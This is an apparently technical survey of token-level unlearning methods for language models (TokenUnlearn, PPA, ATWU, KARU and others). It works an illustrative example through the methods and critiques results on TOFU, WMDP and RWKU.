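|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | at most 0.018 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.039 | at least 0.199 |

A token's probability $p$ limits how high or low the entropy can be. For a fixed $p$, entropy is lowest if one alternative gets all the remaining probability and highest if the remainder is spread evenly over the vocabulary, here 32,000 tokens. At $p = 0.999$, so little probability remains that the entropy at "Tallinn" is less than a tenth of the entropy at "was", however the remainder is distributed. ETW therefore doesn't help when the model is nearly certain.

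Koh and colleagues found that SimImp and SatImp gave low weights to some key tokens because the model predicted them with high confidence. Before unlearning, the average probability of key tokens was above 0.95. SatImp can partly recover during training, since the weight on "Tallinn" rises about sixtyfold if updates for other tokens happen to lower its probability to 0.9. Until then, the loss term for "Tallinn" has almost no effect. WGA gives "Tallinn" nearly full weight from the start, but the factor $1-p$ makes the initial gradient on its logit tiny, so WGA also begins by changing other tokens.

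Comparing the model with one that never saw the text would reveal the secret, since the two models' probabilities for it would differ by about 0.99. A developer who can't make that comparison can at least list the tokens to which the model assigns a probability above 0.99 before unlearning, and check them against the deletion request. In the Velling answer, that list would contain "Tallinn" and few other tokens.

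## Testing how much each token matters by hiding it

Scores that favor low-probability tokens give almost no weight to a perfectly memorized birthplace, because the model predicts "Tallinn" as confidently as "was". Hiding part of the input, such as the person's name, can distinguish the two tokens. Without the name, the model can still guess "was" from the grammar, but it has lost the cue for "Tallinn". The change in a token's probability when other input is hidden is therefore a possible measure of its importance.

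### Hiding a name in the Velling sentence

Suppose a program blanks out "Mara Velling" in the question "Where and when was Mara Velling born?" Before the model predicts the next token, the program can either leave the answer unchanged or blank out the name in the answer too. The table gives made-up probabilities for both cases. The shift is the absolute change in log probability.

| Token | Name visible | Hidden in question only | Shift | Hidden in question and answer | Shift |
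|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.98 | 0.001 | 6.89 | 0.001 | 6.89 |
| Velling | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.001 | 6.90 |
| was | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| born | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| in | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Tallinn | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3.81 |
| in | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1961 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 3.34 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

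When the name is hidden everywhere, the probability of "Tallinn" drops sharply and that of "was" hardly changes. The test works just as well when the model has memorized the city perfectly. If "Tallinn" started at 0.999 instead of 0.90, its shift would be 3.91.

Hiding the name only in the question doesn't work, because the answer begins with "Mara Velling was born in". This puts the name back in the model's input before it predicts the city.

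### How TokenUnlearn scores a token

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, built a method called TokenUnlearn on this kind of test. For question-answer data, a tagger finds the nouns in the question and the program masks all of them. The knowledge signal for token $s_i$ is the shift

$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i}) - \log p(s_i\mid \tilde{s}_{<i})\right|$$

where $\tilde{s}_{<i}$ is the preceding text with the nouns masked. The program adds a second signal, the entropy $H_i$ of the model's prediction, to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly. It rescales both signals to run from 0 to 1 within each text, and combines them:

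$$\phi_i = \alpha\,\bar{\Delta}_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{H}_i, \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

Hard selection keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores in each text. Soft weighting gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_i/\tau}$, with $\tau = 0.5$.

For the Velling answer, 20% means two tokens. With the entropies from the ETW example and the name hidden only in the question, the highest scores are 0.71 for "Mara", 0.31 for "1961" and 0.18 for "Tallinn". Hard selection picks "Mara" and "1961" but not "Tallinn". With the name hidden everywhere, "Mara" and "Velling" score 0.71 and 0.70, ahead of "1961" at 0.64 and "Tallinn" at 0.56, so hard selection picks the name and neither fact.

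The name scores high because the model copies it from the question. The model remembers the forget set in both runs, although Wu and Zhou describe the idea as comparing predictions with and without access to it. The shift measures how much a prediction depends on the question, and a copied word depends on it completely. Dropping words repeated from the question would fix this, as it does for noun masks.

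Soft weighting barely distinguishes the tokens. All scores lie between 0 and 1, so with $\tau = 0.5$ the largest weight is at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest. In the question-only case, "Tallinn" and "1961" together get 23% of the weight, compared with 22% under equal weights.

Wu and Zhou's pseudocode recomputes the scores for every batch using the current model. Once the model has forgotten "Tallinn", the probability is low with or without the name, so the shift shrinks toward zero. Hard selection must still fill its quota and could therefore start selecting ordinary tokens. The entropy signal works in the opposite direction, since entropy rises as the model loses a fact.

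Wu and Zhou don't check their scores against labelled tokens. Yüce and colleagues checked entropy alone against the labels from TIF, and it ranked the tokens in TOFU answers with an AUC of about 0.67 to 0.68.

Independent evidence supports hiding names in particular. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each input token. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix formed from the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's vector. For a single loss value, this equals the squared length of the gradient. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average for words naming the subject was 2.7 times that for other words on TOFU, and 1.9 times on the two other datasets.

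PERMU, the method in the same paper, hides these sensitive words rather than training the model to forget them. It adds random noise to the subject's vectors, so the model stops ranking the fact highly and instead predicts words that suit the grammar and context. PERMU then subtracts a multiple of the original predictions from these noisy ones and trains the model to match the result, without anyone having to choose target tokens in the answer.

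### Results for the eight variants

Wu and Zhou applied hard selection and soft weighting to four forget losses: gradient ascent (GA), WGA, a token-by-token version of NPO, and RMU, which pushes the network's hidden states on the forget text toward a random vector. They tested the eight combinations by having Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B forget 10% of the TOFU authors. A retain term kept each model's predictions on other data close to the original model's. Each cell gives extraction strength on the retain set, then on the forget set.

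| Method | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| GA | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.45 / 0.17 |
| GA, hard | 0.28 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.07 | 0.66 / 0.12 |
| GA, soft | 0.28 / 0.14 | 0.57 / 0.09 | 0.65 / 0.12 |
| WGA | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.64 / 0.13 | 0.58 / 0.11 |
| WGA, hard | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.68 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.07 |
| WGA, soft | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.12 |
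| NPO | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.17 |
| NPO, hard | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.64 / 0.11 |
| NPO, soft | 0.28 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.13 |
| RMU | 0.24 / 0.14 | 0.30 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.14 |
| RMU, hard | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.43 / 0.07 | 0.58 / 0.08 |
| RMU, soft | 0.24 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.08 | 0.55 / 0.13 |

Every hard variant beat its baseline on both scores for all three models, and also on TOFU's forget quality and general usefulness. On Llama-2-7B, the gain in retained knowledge was large for gradient ascent (0.42 to 0.63) and small for WGA (0.64 to 0.68), because WGA's saturation had already prevented much of the damage that selection could have.

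On WMDP, Wu and Zhou masked noun phrases in the passages because the passages have no accompanying questions to mask. The table gives accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions, where lower is better, and on the general exam MMLU, where higher is better.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: biology | Cyber | MMLU | Qwen-3-8B: biology | Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.1 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 75.9 | 54.3 | 66.3 |
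| GA | 42.2 | 27.4 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 56.2 |
| GA, hard | 42.1 | 23.2 | 52.3 | 47.2 | 31.6 | 58.6 |
| GA, soft | 43.3 | 24.5 | 52.0 | 46.4 | 33.1 | 58.1 |
| WGA | 38.4 | 26.1 | 53.2 | 43.1 | 28.7 | 58.2 |
| WGA, hard | 36.5 | 24.6 | 53.8 | 41.5 | 26.0 | 60.4 |
| WGA, soft | 35.3 | 24.2 | 51.6 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 34.7 | 25.5 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| NPO, hard | 32.8 | 24.8 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 25.4 | 61.6 |
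| NPO, soft | 33.7 | 25.8 | 55.4 | 41.5 | 26.6 | 61.8 |
| RMU | 36.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 42.4 | 30.2 | 57.5 |
| RMU, hard | 35.6 | 25.4 | 54.1 | 42.0 | 26.2 | 62.3 |
| RMU, soft | 36.5 | 25.1 | 52.3 | 42.6 | 26.8 | 60.4 |

The hard variants again won every comparison, though mostly by one to four points. On Llama-2-7B, each soft variant did worse than its baseline on at least one measure, if the conversation test MT-Bench is included.

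It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from masking. The researchers varied the entropy signal's share of the score from 10% to 60%, and the retain score stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. They did not test entropy alone or a randomly chosen fifth of the tokens. A random fifth would be a useful control, because hard selection also changes the size of each update. They also varied the share of tokens selected and found 20% best. At 60%, the retain score fell to about 0.63 and the forget score rose to about 0.13, close to WGA's scores without selection.

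### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou also give a theoretical reason why selection should help. Each token $i$ produces its own gradient $g_i$, and an update follows the weighted sum $\hat{g} = \sum_i \omega_i g_i$. They suppose that the directions in parameter space that remove the unwanted knowledge form a small subspace $\mathcal{U}$. The part of the update inside $\mathcal{U}$ is signal, and the part at right angles to it is noise:

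$$\text{SNR}(\hat g) = \frac{\|P_{\mathcal{U}}\,\hat g\|^2}{\|P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}\,\hat g\|^2}$$

Here $P$ stands for projection, the part of a vector that lies in the given subspace. The paper assumes that $\mathcal{U}$ exists, but does not estimate this subspace for any model or measure its size.

The next premise is that, on average, the gradients of the critical tokens $\mathcal{K}$ lie in $\mathcal{U}$ and the gradients of all other tokens lie at right angles to it. In the Velling sentence, the gradients for "Tallinn" and "1961" would point only in useful directions, and the gradient for "was" only in harmful or irrelevant ones. Wu and Zhou say this reflects an empirical observation, but they report no gradient measurements. The premise can't be exactly true, because an update for "Tallinn" also changes the prediction of "was".

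They also assume that the noise from different tokens is only loosely correlated, with a constant $\rho$ as the limit. For a text of $T$ tokens, the expected noise then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}\hat g\|^2 \;\le\; \big(1+\rho(T-1)\big)\sum_i \omega_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|P_{\mathcal{U}^\perp}g_i\|^2$$

If every token is equally noisy, keeping a fifth of them cuts this bound by 80%. If the selection also contains every critical token, the signal stays the same, so the ratio should improve by a factor of about $T/|\mathcal{K}|$. For the Velling sentence, this factor is 9/2, or 4.5.

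The last step compares two upper bounds, which doesn't prove the improvement. A quantity that is at most 9 can still be smaller than one that is at most 2. The noise from many tokens could partly cancel in the full sum, so Wu and Zhou would need a lower bound on the noise of the unselected update.

Finally, the argument depends on the masking score finding $\mathcal{K}$. The appendix states that the score is proportional to a token's signal, but its proof sketch assumes that context-dependent predictions have gradients in $\mathcal{U}$. The name in the Velling answer is a counterexample, because it has the largest shift but its gradient should be mostly noise.

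Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, compared predictions before and after unlearning. The predictions changed mostly on the tokens that state the fact and much less elsewhere, which supports the view that a few critical tokens hold the knowledge. But the comparison covers only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show that the gradients separate in the way the theory requires.

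### Forgetting one digit of a phone number

Xu and colleagues define the target of unlearning as the model's prediction at the first token of a fact, such as the start of a book's title. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models*, had already tested the effect of unlearning a single token. Their method, PPA, protects phone numbers and addresses in three stages.

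It begins with what they call sensitivity analysis, though this stage hides nothing. The program writes out the person's name, the type of information and the private sequence, then reads off the model's loss $H_k$ on each token. The memorization factor is the relative drop in loss from one token to the next:

$$D_k = \frac{H_k - H_{k+1}}{H_k}$$

A high value means that token $k$ was harder to predict than the token after it. The interpretation is that knowing token $k$ made the rest easier to predict. The key token was the digit right after the area code in one phone number, and the first piece of the word "Suite" in one address.

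The factor ignores the size of the loss. In the Velling sentence, "Tallinn" has a loss of 0.105 and the next "in" has 0.062, so $D$ is 0.41. For "was" and "born", the losses are 0.051 and 0.030, so $D$ is also 0.41. A drop in loss also doesn't prove that the later token depends on the earlier one. Replacing the earlier token and checking the later one would test that directly.

The second stage, selective forgetting, applies gradient ascent only to the key token. The third, memory implanting, trains the model normally on a made-up number or address for the same person.

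Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b on Enron's emails, which exposed the phone numbers of 468 people and the addresses of 790. They attacked the model with reworded questions, standard prompts and prompts optimized by training. The risk score adds up, over all people, how closely the model's output matches the true information. Lower risk scores and lower perplexity are better.

| Treatment | Phone risk | Perplexity | Address risk | Perplexity |
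|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8 | 16.2 | 60.8 | 16.2 |
| Implanting only | 21.7 | 14.6 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Gradient ascent on whole sequence | 0.0 | $3.2\times10^{11}$ | 2.9 | infinite |
| Gradient ascent on key token | 0.0 | 297.8 | 2.9 | infinite |
| Whole sequence, then implanting | 0.2 | 16.3 | 6.7 | 33.6 |
| Key token, then implanting (PPA) | 0.0 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 19.5 |
| Always first token, then implanting | 26.7 | 15.2 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
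| Always second token, then implanting | 2.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 17.4 |
| Always third token, then implanting | 1.1 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 25.9 |

PPA removed the phone numbers without making the model's writing worse, but most of the preserved utility came from implanting. Gradient ascent on the key token alone still ruined the model. For phone numbers, forgetting the whole sequence before implanting was almost as good as PPA, and always forgetting the third token came close without any analysis. Choosing the token helped more with addresses, where perplexity was 19.5 for PPA and 33.6 for forgetting the whole sequence. In the address test, PPA still lowered GPT-4o's rating of the model's email completions from 5.0 to 3.6 out of 10.

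Other runs gave similar results. PPA also reduced the phone risk to zero on LLaMA3-8b, but trained prompts extracted more address information from that model after PPA than after implanting alone (25.8 against 18.2). When Kuo and colleagues had LLaMA2-7b also forget the tokens that follow the key token, the address risk under standard prompts fell only from 4.7 to 4.4, and the email score dropped to 2.9.

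### When one missing token is enough

A model recites a memorized number one digit at a time. If it gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.99, the whole number has a probability of about 0.90. Lowering one digit's probability to 0.001 lowers the whole number's to about 0.0009. The model will probably write a wrong digit there, which becomes part of the context for the next one. The memorized ending no longer fits that context, so the remaining digits will be wrong too.

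Forgetting a token protects later tokens only if they depend on it. For example, a model that has forgotten "Tallinn" might write "Mara Velling was born in Riga in". If it learned the year from her name, it can still finish with "1961". It can also answer "When was Mara Velling born?" without mentioning the city. To protect two separate facts, the developer has to make the model forget a token in each.

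An attacker can also supply the missing token, which Kuo and colleagues tested with prompts that contained the number up to and including the key digit. PPA's risk score was then 12.1, and the attack recovered 9.8 complete numbers. With implanting alone, 69.1 numbers were recoverable, so PPA still prevented most of the leaks, probably because the model had also learned a false number. Gradient ascent on the whole sequence left only 1.8 numbers recoverable but ruined the model.

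An attacker who has the area code could try all ten possible digits and see which one the model continues with the most confidence. The attacks in the paper assume access to the model's probabilities, which would make this comparison easy. A forgotten surname or street name is much harder to guess this way.

### What the extra test costs

Confidence scores such as WGA, SatImp and ETW need no extra runs of the model, because a training step already computes every token's probability. TokenUnlearn needs one more forward pass on the masked text. If unlearning goes through 400 answers five times, recomputing the scores at each step adds 2,000 forward passes, while computing them once beforehand adds 400. Wu and Zhou suggest computing them once to save time, which would also keep the selection from changing as the model forgets.

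PPA takes even less compute, with one pass per private sequence before unlearning. PERMU runs the model on the original and the noisy text, so it also adds about one pass per example. Hiding every token separately would show which tokens depend on which, but it takes one pass per token. For 400 answers of 40 tokens each, that is 16,000 passes per round of scores.

A developer could run the masked pass only on answers that contain a token with a probability above 0.99, since those are the cases where confidence scores fail. In each of these answers, the program should hide the person's name everywhere it appears before the token, including earlier in the answer.

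## Learning the selection during unlearning

Every method so far scores tokens with a rule that someone chose in advance, such as a gap between two models or a formula in the token's probability. Yüce and colleagues instead learn the weights during unlearning, with a method called Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU). ATWU relies on the retain loss, which rises whenever the forget loss damages something the retain set needs. Suppressing "was" raises the retain loss much more than suppressing "Tallinn" does. A token therefore counts as a target to the extent that a model can suppress it and still do as well as possible on the retain set.

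### Retain conflict

Let $R(\theta)$ be the total retain loss and $R^\star$ the lowest value that any parameters can reach. Let $\ell_f^i$ be the forget loss on token $i$ and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value it can take. The retain conflict of a set $A$ of forget tokens is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\Big[R(\theta)-R^\star+\sum_{i\in A}\big(\ell_f^i(\theta)-\ell_f^{\min}\big)\Big]$$

The part before the sum is the extra retain loss, and the sum measures how far the tokens in $A$ are from full suppression. The conflict is zero if one model can suppress all of $A$ with no extra retain loss. Otherwise, it is the smallest total of the two parts that any one model can achieve.

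The definition requires a forget loss with a minimum. This rules out plain gradient ascent, whose loss, $\log p$, falls without limit as $p$ approaches 0. ATWU uses a saturated loss, $p^{\beta}\log p$, which has a minimum of $-1/(e\beta)$ at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the minimum is −0.37 at a probability of 0.37.

A small example shows how the conflict of "was" arises. Suppose the retain set has 20 sentences that begin with a person's name, and 19 of them continue with "was". Suppose also that the model cannot treat Mara Velling's name differently from the others, so that one probability covers all 20 sentences and the forget sentence too. The best probability for the retain set is 0.95. With $\beta=1$, lowering it has these costs:

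| Probability of "was" | Extra retain loss | Forget loss above its minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 1.88 | 0.19 | 2.07 |
| 0.50 | 9.89 | 0.02 | 9.91 |
| 0.37 | 15.49 | 0.00 | 15.49 |

The best compromise is to leave "was" almost unchanged, and its retain conflict is about 0.32. The retain set contains nothing about Velling's birthplace, so if the model stores her birthplace separately from other people's, it can lower the probability of "Tallinn" from 0.90 to 0.37 without affecting the retain set. The retain conflicts of "Tallinn" and "1961" are then both about zero.

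### The recovery theorem

Yüce and colleagues assume that the forget tokens divide cleanly into targets $\mathcal{F}^\star$ and ordinary tokens $\mathcal{S}^\star$. For some $\varepsilon\ge 0$ and $\delta>0$,

$$\kappa(\mathcal{F}^\star)\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(\{i\})\ge\varepsilon+\delta\;\text{ for every } i\in\mathcal{S}^\star$$

A model can suppress all the targets together with a penalty of at most $\varepsilon$, but suppressing even one ordinary token adds at least $\delta$ more.

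The method also needs a budget $\rho$, the share of the forget set's tokens to select. The forget loss is never positive, so without a budget, selecting more tokens could always lower the training objective. With a budget, the task is to find the model parameters and 0-or-1 weights that together minimise the token-weighted objective, with exactly $\rho N$ of the $N$ weights equal to 1. By the theorem, if $\rho$ is at most the true share of targets $\rho^\star$, every best solution selects only targets, and if $\rho$ equals $\rho^\star$, it selects all of them.

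The proof is short:

1. For a fixed selection $A$ of $\rho N$ tokens, the lowest objective that any model can reach is $R^\star+\rho N\,\ell_f^{\min}+\kappa(A)$. This is the definition of $\kappa$, rearranged.
2. Only $\kappa(A)$ depends on which tokens are in $A$, so the best selection is the one with the lowest conflict.
3. Adding a token to a set never lowers its conflict, because the extra term in the sum cannot be negative. Any selection made up of targets therefore has a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$.
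4. For the same reason, a selection with an ordinary token in it has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$, so it cannot be the best.

A budget of two tokens allows 36 possible pairs from the nine tokens in the Velling sentence. $R^\star$ is 3.97, and each selected token can lower the objective by at most 0.37. Selecting "Tallinn" and "1961" brings the objective down to 3.23. Selecting "was" and "Tallinn" can only bring it down to 3.55, because either "was" stays probable or the model does worse on the 20 retain sentences. Minimizing the objective therefore favors "Tallinn" and "1961" over that pair without anyone having to label the tokens.

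### Training the scorer and the model in turns

Computing the conflict of a single token would take a full training run, so ATWU searches for the weights and the model together. It replaces the 0-or-1 weights with a scorer, a single list of numbers $w$ that it multiplies with the hidden state $h$ at each token:

$$g = \sigma(\langle w, h\rangle)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The list $w$ starts at zero, so every token starts with a score of one half. Because all tokens share $w$, the scorer has to learn patterns instead of a separate score for each token. When Yüce and colleagues trained such a simple scorer directly on the ChatGPT labels from TIF, it needed about a fifth of one pass through the data to separate targets from ordinary tokens well.

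Without labels, the scorer and the model minimise the same objective:

$$\alpha R(\theta)+\gamma\sum g\,p^{\beta g}\log p+\lambda_H\sum H(g)+\lambda_\rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum g-\rho\Big)^2$$

$\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_\rho$ set the strength of each term. $H(g)$ is the entropy of the score, which is highest at one half and zero at 0 and 1, so this term pushes scores toward 0 or 1. The last term, which keeps the average score near the budget, matters most in practice. On the 10% TOFU task, judged forget quality stayed around 50 without it and was between 65 and 71 with it.

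The score appears twice in the forget loss, as a weight and inside the exponent. Putting it in the exponent gives uncertain tokens a stronger update, because a smaller exponent weakens the saturation, although Yüce and colleagues write that it makes the update gentler. With $\beta=7$, their setting for TOFU, a token with a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 0.044, compared with 0.004 if the score were only a weight. The stronger update may help by letting forgetting continue while the scores are still uncertain.

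After every five model updates with the scores held fixed, the program updates the scorer with the model held fixed. Under the simpler loss with $\beta=1$, a full score on "was" lowers the objective by 0.05 as long as the retain loss holds that token's probability at 0.95. A full score on "Tallinn" lowers the objective by 0.37 once the forget loss has brought its probability down to 0.37. Since the budget limits the total score, moving score from "was" to "Tallinn" lowers the objective further. The scorer learns to make this shift, and the next model updates then put more weight on unlearning "Tallinn".

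Learning the selection only works after some forgetting has happened. A fact with a probability of 0.999 lowers the objective by 0.001, far less than "was" does, so training doesn't lead the scorer to select it. Yüce and colleagues confirmed that a scorer trained on the original TOFU model failed to find the targets, while the same scorer trained on a model that had never seen the forget set found most of them.

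They also varied the training procedure on a model with one billion parameters:

| Scorer training | UQ on the 10% TOFU task |
|---|---|
| Update after every 5 model steps (standard) | 66.6 |
| Update after every 10 model steps | 63.4 |
| Update after every model step | 31.1 |
| Update scorer and model simultaneously | 35.4 |
| Train on the original model, then freeze | 26.1 |
| Train on the original model, then keep updating | 24.7 |
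| Reuse the finished scorer from an earlier run, frozen | 71.6 |

A fully trained scorer did better than one that was still learning, which suggests running ATWU twice, first to train the scorer and then to unlearn on a fresh copy of the model. That doubles the compute but still requires no labels or auxiliary language model.

### Results

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% TOFU task and Phi-3-Mini on ten public figures from RWKU. WGA is the natural comparison because it uses a saturated loss without token scores.

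| Task | Method | Judged forget quality ↑ | Retain degradation ↓ | UQ ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 |
| TOFU | ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 |
| RWKU | WGA | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| RWKU | ATWU | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

ATWU had the highest UQ on both benchmarks. On TOFU, the paper's text reports a 5.8-point lead over RMU, but its table shows another method, JensUn, at 88.3, only 3.4 points behind ATWU. JensUn badly damaged the model's writing, which is a fair reason to set it aside, though UQ doesn't capture that damage.

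ATWU's advantage over WGA shrinks from 30 points on TOFU to 7 on RWKU. RWKU is harder because the forget set contains paragraphs about a person, but the model is tested with questions about that person. Even with ATWU, the model lost more than a fifth of its judged score on related knowledge it was meant to keep.

The scorer can also supply weights for other forget losses. On RWKU, Yüce and colleagues added it to NPO, to SimNPO (a version of NPO without the frozen reference model) and to DPO, which trains the model to prefer an alternative answer over the original.

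| Forget loss | UQ without ATWU | UQ with ATWU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| NPO | 8.5 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| SimNPO | 22.1 | 37.8 | 15.7 |
| Saturated gradient ascent | 51.9 | 58.7 | 6.8 |

UQ understates the gain for DPO. Unweighted DPO scored 17.0 on damage and 12.3 on forgetting, and UQ counts the difference of −4.7 as zero. ATWU improved all four losses, but the choice of loss mattered more than the scorer, since saturated gradient ascent without ATWU beat the other three losses with it. An experiment with oracle labels on TOFU also suggests that the loss matters more.

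### Weak points in the argument

The developer has to guess the budget. If the guess is too low, the theorem guarantees that every selected token is a target, but some facts stay in the model. If it is too high, the selection has to include ordinary tokens, and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a budget of three tokens in nine, the third choice would probably be the second "in". The paper lists the other settings its search selected but gives no value for $\rho$, so a developer can't start from the paper's value.

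The second "in" also shows why real text may not separate cleanly. A model that never saw the Velling sentence gives this token a probability of 0.60, so lowering the probability from 0.94 to 0.60 does no harm on the retain set. At 0.60, the token's forget loss is 0.06 above the minimum, so its conflict is at most 0.06, much closer to that of "Tallinn" than to that of "was".

A more basic problem is that the conflict of "was" depends on assuming that the model can't treat Velling's name differently from others. A model with billions of parameters could learn to avoid "was" only after "Mara Velling", without any retain loss, and the conflict would then be close to zero for every token in the sentence. The definition allows this because it covers all possible parameters. Actual unlearning takes few steps from the original model, and a step that lowers the probability of "was" after one name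 lowers it after others too. ATWU probably works because of this spillover in training, which the theorem doesn't describe.

Under this criterion, what counts as ordinary also depends on the retain set. As under the origin criterion, "the capital of Estonia" becomes a target if no retain text mentions Estonia. One of the paper's tests suggests that the scorer learns to recognise facts in general. Yüce and colleagues gave the scorer from TOFU two sentences about real people, and it scored "swimming" highly for Michael Phelps and "Bo" and "Sunny" highly for Barack Obama's dogs. They present this as evidence that the scorer transfers to new text. It does, but such a scorer would probably select both private and public facts in a document that mixes them.

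The theorem applies to a simpler objective than the one in the experiments. With the score only as a weight, a token with a score of 0.1 can contribute a tenth as much as one with a score of 1, so the objective favors high scores on tokens that are easy to suppress. With the score in the exponent as well, the lowest value of each token's term is

$$\min_p\; g\,p^{\beta g}\log p = -\frac{1}{e\beta}$$

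for every score above zero. A token with a low score can reach the same minimum at a lower probability, so this reason to prefer high scores disappears. Yüce and colleagues call the gap between theory and practice slight. They also prove that large enough penalties force the weights to 0 or 1 and onto the budget, but for a forget set of 16,000 tokens, the proof requires a budget penalty in the hundreds of millions or more. They used 15, and say that in practice the penalties only guide the scorer.

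Small forget sets give the scorer little to learn from. The 1% TOFU task has 40 answers. At 32 answers per model update, ten passes over the data make about 13 model updates, during which the scorer is updated two or three times, compared with about 25 times on the 10% task. On the 1% task, ATWU scored 50.0 with the 8B model and 29.5 with the 1B model, while DPO scored 70.6 and 72.2.

The final scores come from single runs, partly because one full evaluation costs about $180 in judge model fees. The ablations give a sense of how much the scores can change. They used an earlier version of the code, in which ATWU scored 66.6, compared with 78.1 in the final version on the same model and task. This difference is larger than ATWU's lead over WGA on RWKU.

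### Rewarding and penalising single tokens

ATWU still trains on the fixed text of the forget set. Xu and colleagues' method, KARU, instead uses reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program rewards or penalises them. This catches facts in wordings that never appear in the forget set. KARU builds on *RULE* (2025), which first trains the model to refuse questions about the forget set, so that there are refusals to reward. Reinforcement learning then rewards refusals for those questions and informative answers for others. To help the model distinguish the two kinds of question, *RULE* also includes questions made by replacing the person in a forget question with someone else.

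*RULE* gives one reward to the whole answer. Xu and colleagues measured how few tokens in the models' answers carry knowledge: under 10% on RWKU and at most about 17% on MUSE. They derive a reward for each token from the aim that the model's predictions should match those of a reference model trained without the forget set. If $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's probability for a token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's, the ideal reward is

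$$r^* = -\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

For the Velling sentence, this is the loss difference from the first table with its sign reversed, which gives −4.50 for "Tallinn", −3.75 for "1961" and −0.01 for "was". The reference model doesn't exist in practice, so KARU keeps only the sign. On a forget question, a knowledge token gets −1, a token in a refusal gets +1 and any other token gets 0. On a retain question, the signs are reversed.

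To find the knowledge tokens, the program runs a named-entity recognizer, BERT-Large-NER, on the questions and answers in the forget set. It then removes noisy entities, merges different mentions of the same entity and adds any target in the reference answer that the recognizer missed. The refusal tokens come from a list of templates such as "I cannot provide". The name of the person to forget counts as a refusal token if it appears in the question or in a refusal template, since a polite refusal may well repeat it.

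In training, the rewards target tokens less precisely than this list suggests. Xu and colleagues measure the push on a token by its return, the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer. If the model writes "Mara Velling was born in Tallinn in 1961.", the two parts of the name earn +1 each and the two facts −1 each. The return is −2 for "was", "born", the first "in" and "Tallinn", because each of these sums includes both penalties. The two facts receive 27% of the total push, compared with 22% if every token received the same. Penalising the words that lead up to a leak makes sense when the aim is a refusal, but it isn't token selection in the strict sense.

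KARU adds an entropy term that spreads out the model's predictions at knowledge tokens, so that the model doesn't replace the fact with another confident guess. To check that high entropy resembles ignorance, Xu and colleagues compared 50 invented facts with 50 real ones. The average entropy was 3.96 for the invented facts and 1.42 for the real ones. KARU also draws retain examples more often if their hidden states lie close to those of the forget set, because unlearning harms the model's performance on these examples most.

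They tested each addition on RWKU with Llama-3-8B and two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The forget score averages ROUGE-L recall on fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts. The retain score comes from questions about related facts.

| Method | Forget score ↓ | Adversarial prompts only ↓ | Retain score ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
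| NPO | 31.5 | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| *RULE*, PPO | 30.3 | 34.2 | 61.4 |
| + token rewards | 27.7 | 39.0 | 63.9 |
| + entropy term | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| + retain sampling (KARU) | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| *RULE*, GRPO | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| + token rewards | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| + entropy term | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| + retain sampling (KARU) | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

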